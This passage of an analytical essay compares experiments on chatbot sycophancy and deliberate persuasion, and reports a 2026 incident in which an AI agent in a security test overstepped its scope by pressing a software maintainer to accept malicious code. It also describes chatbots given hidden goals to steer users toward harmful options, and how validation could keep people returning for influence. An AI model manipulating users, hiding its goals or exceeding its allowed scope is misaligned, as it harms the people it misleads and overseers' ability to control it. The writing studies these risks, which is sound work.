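If deliberate persuasion works mainly through information and sycophancy works mainly through validation, we may learn little about deliberate influence from the accidental cases. A long list of facts probably did little to convince Ruth that her chatbot loves her. A system that can produce 37 claims about rail policy isn't necessarily better than GPT-4o at making a lonely person feel special. On this view, we should estimate deliberate influence over political opinions from the persuasion experiments alone, without counting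 the delusions as evidence.

Validation and information could also work together, with validation keeping people in the conversation while information changes their minds. Suppose each conversation moves Priya one lasting point towards a target. Validation doesn't change her views directly, but it leads her to have 20 conversations instead of 5. It is then responsible for 15 of the 20 points, even though a single-conversation experiment would find no effect. In practice persuasion fades, which would give a manipulator another reason to want return visits.

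There are some signs that the two mix easily. In the voice study, sycophancy made people feel that the chatbot agreed with them even when it was arguing for a fixed position. The chatbot that Sabour and colleagues supplied with tactics mostly used pleasant ones rather than guilt. Its most common tactic was making the user feel good, which it used in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It didn't persuade more people than the version without the list of tactics, but participants had agreed to finish a ten-turn conversation, so it couldn't benefit from keeping them interested.

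The two also overlap, because sycophantic chatbots supply information too. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths showed that a biased selection of facts can mislead people without any praise. A chatbot given a goal selects facts that suit that goal, rather than the user's view as a sycophantic one does. In the voice study, GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 73% of conversations when it had no assigned position and in 88% or more when it was given one.

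This overlap gives the imitation step some support when the beliefs are opinions about public questions, since a model that can find facts to back whatever the user believes can usually find facts to back a different view. The support is much weaker for beliefs about love, grand missions or messages from a conscious machine, because nobody has shown that a system can produce such beliefs in people who weren't already drawn to them.

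### An agent that met a refusal

In July 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, tried to persuade someone who was not part of a persuasion experiment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity challenges with such agents. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could complete its challenge by getting malicious code into a stranger's software project. It pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

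Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that agents went beyond the intended scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, that this case was the most serious of the 10, and that the institute found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the case provides little evidence of how often models in ordinary use would do this.

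The refusal is encouraging, but the outcome was closer than it might suggest. A student who had warned the maintainer told Reuters that the agent's replies made him start to doubt his conclusion, and that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI. He then tested the code and confirmed that it was malicious. A reliable check protected people when the stakes were high, as in the formal models.

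One failure is very weak evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. Even if nine in ten succeeded, the first would still have a 10% chance of failing. We are also more likely to hear about attempts that fail in public than about those that succeed quietly. And the agent was talking to strangers who had no reason to trust it, in a discussion where others could examine its claims. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about a chatbot that has had a month of friendly conversation with the person it is trying to influence.

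### The studies side by side

The table sets these experiments beside the earlier ones on sycophancy. Their effects are not directly comparable, because the outcomes and control groups differ.

| Study | The system's goal | Direction, relative to the user's view | Contact | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (real quarrels) | None beyond approving or disapproving | Towards it or against it | Eight turns | Feeling in the right, 1 to 7 | 1.0 point higher with approval than with disapproval |
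| Batista and Griffiths | None (ordinary chatbot) | Towards it | About 5 minutes | Finding the rule | 5.9%, against 29.5% with random examples |
| Frantzi and colleagues, no position | None | Towards the model's own leaning | About 10 minutes | View of feminism, 0 to 10 | 0.37 points |
| Frantzi and colleagues, fixed position | Maintain a stance | Either | About 10 minutes | View of feminism, 0 to 10 | 0.96 or 0.38 points towards the stance |
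| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden, to promote a harmful option | Usually away from the best option | At least 10 turns per decision | Shift to a harmful option | About 30 percentage points more than with a helpful chatbot |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Covert, with or without an instruction to manipulate | Either | At least 5 turns | Beliefs and small commitments | The instruction clearly helped on 2 of 12 outcomes |
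| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Win support for a policy | Either | Median 14 minutes | Support, 0 to 100 | About 14 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Raise money | Not classified | Median 10 minutes | Share of a £1 bonus | 21 pence, against 7 for canvassers |

These studies involved far less contact than the weeks or months in the crisis cases, where the chatbots had no persuasive goal. The 19 deluded users whose logs Moore and colleagues collected had exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages with their chatbots, while the median policy conversation had six turns, or about 12 messages. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. None of the studies tested a chatbot that agrees with someone for weeks before it begins to steer them.
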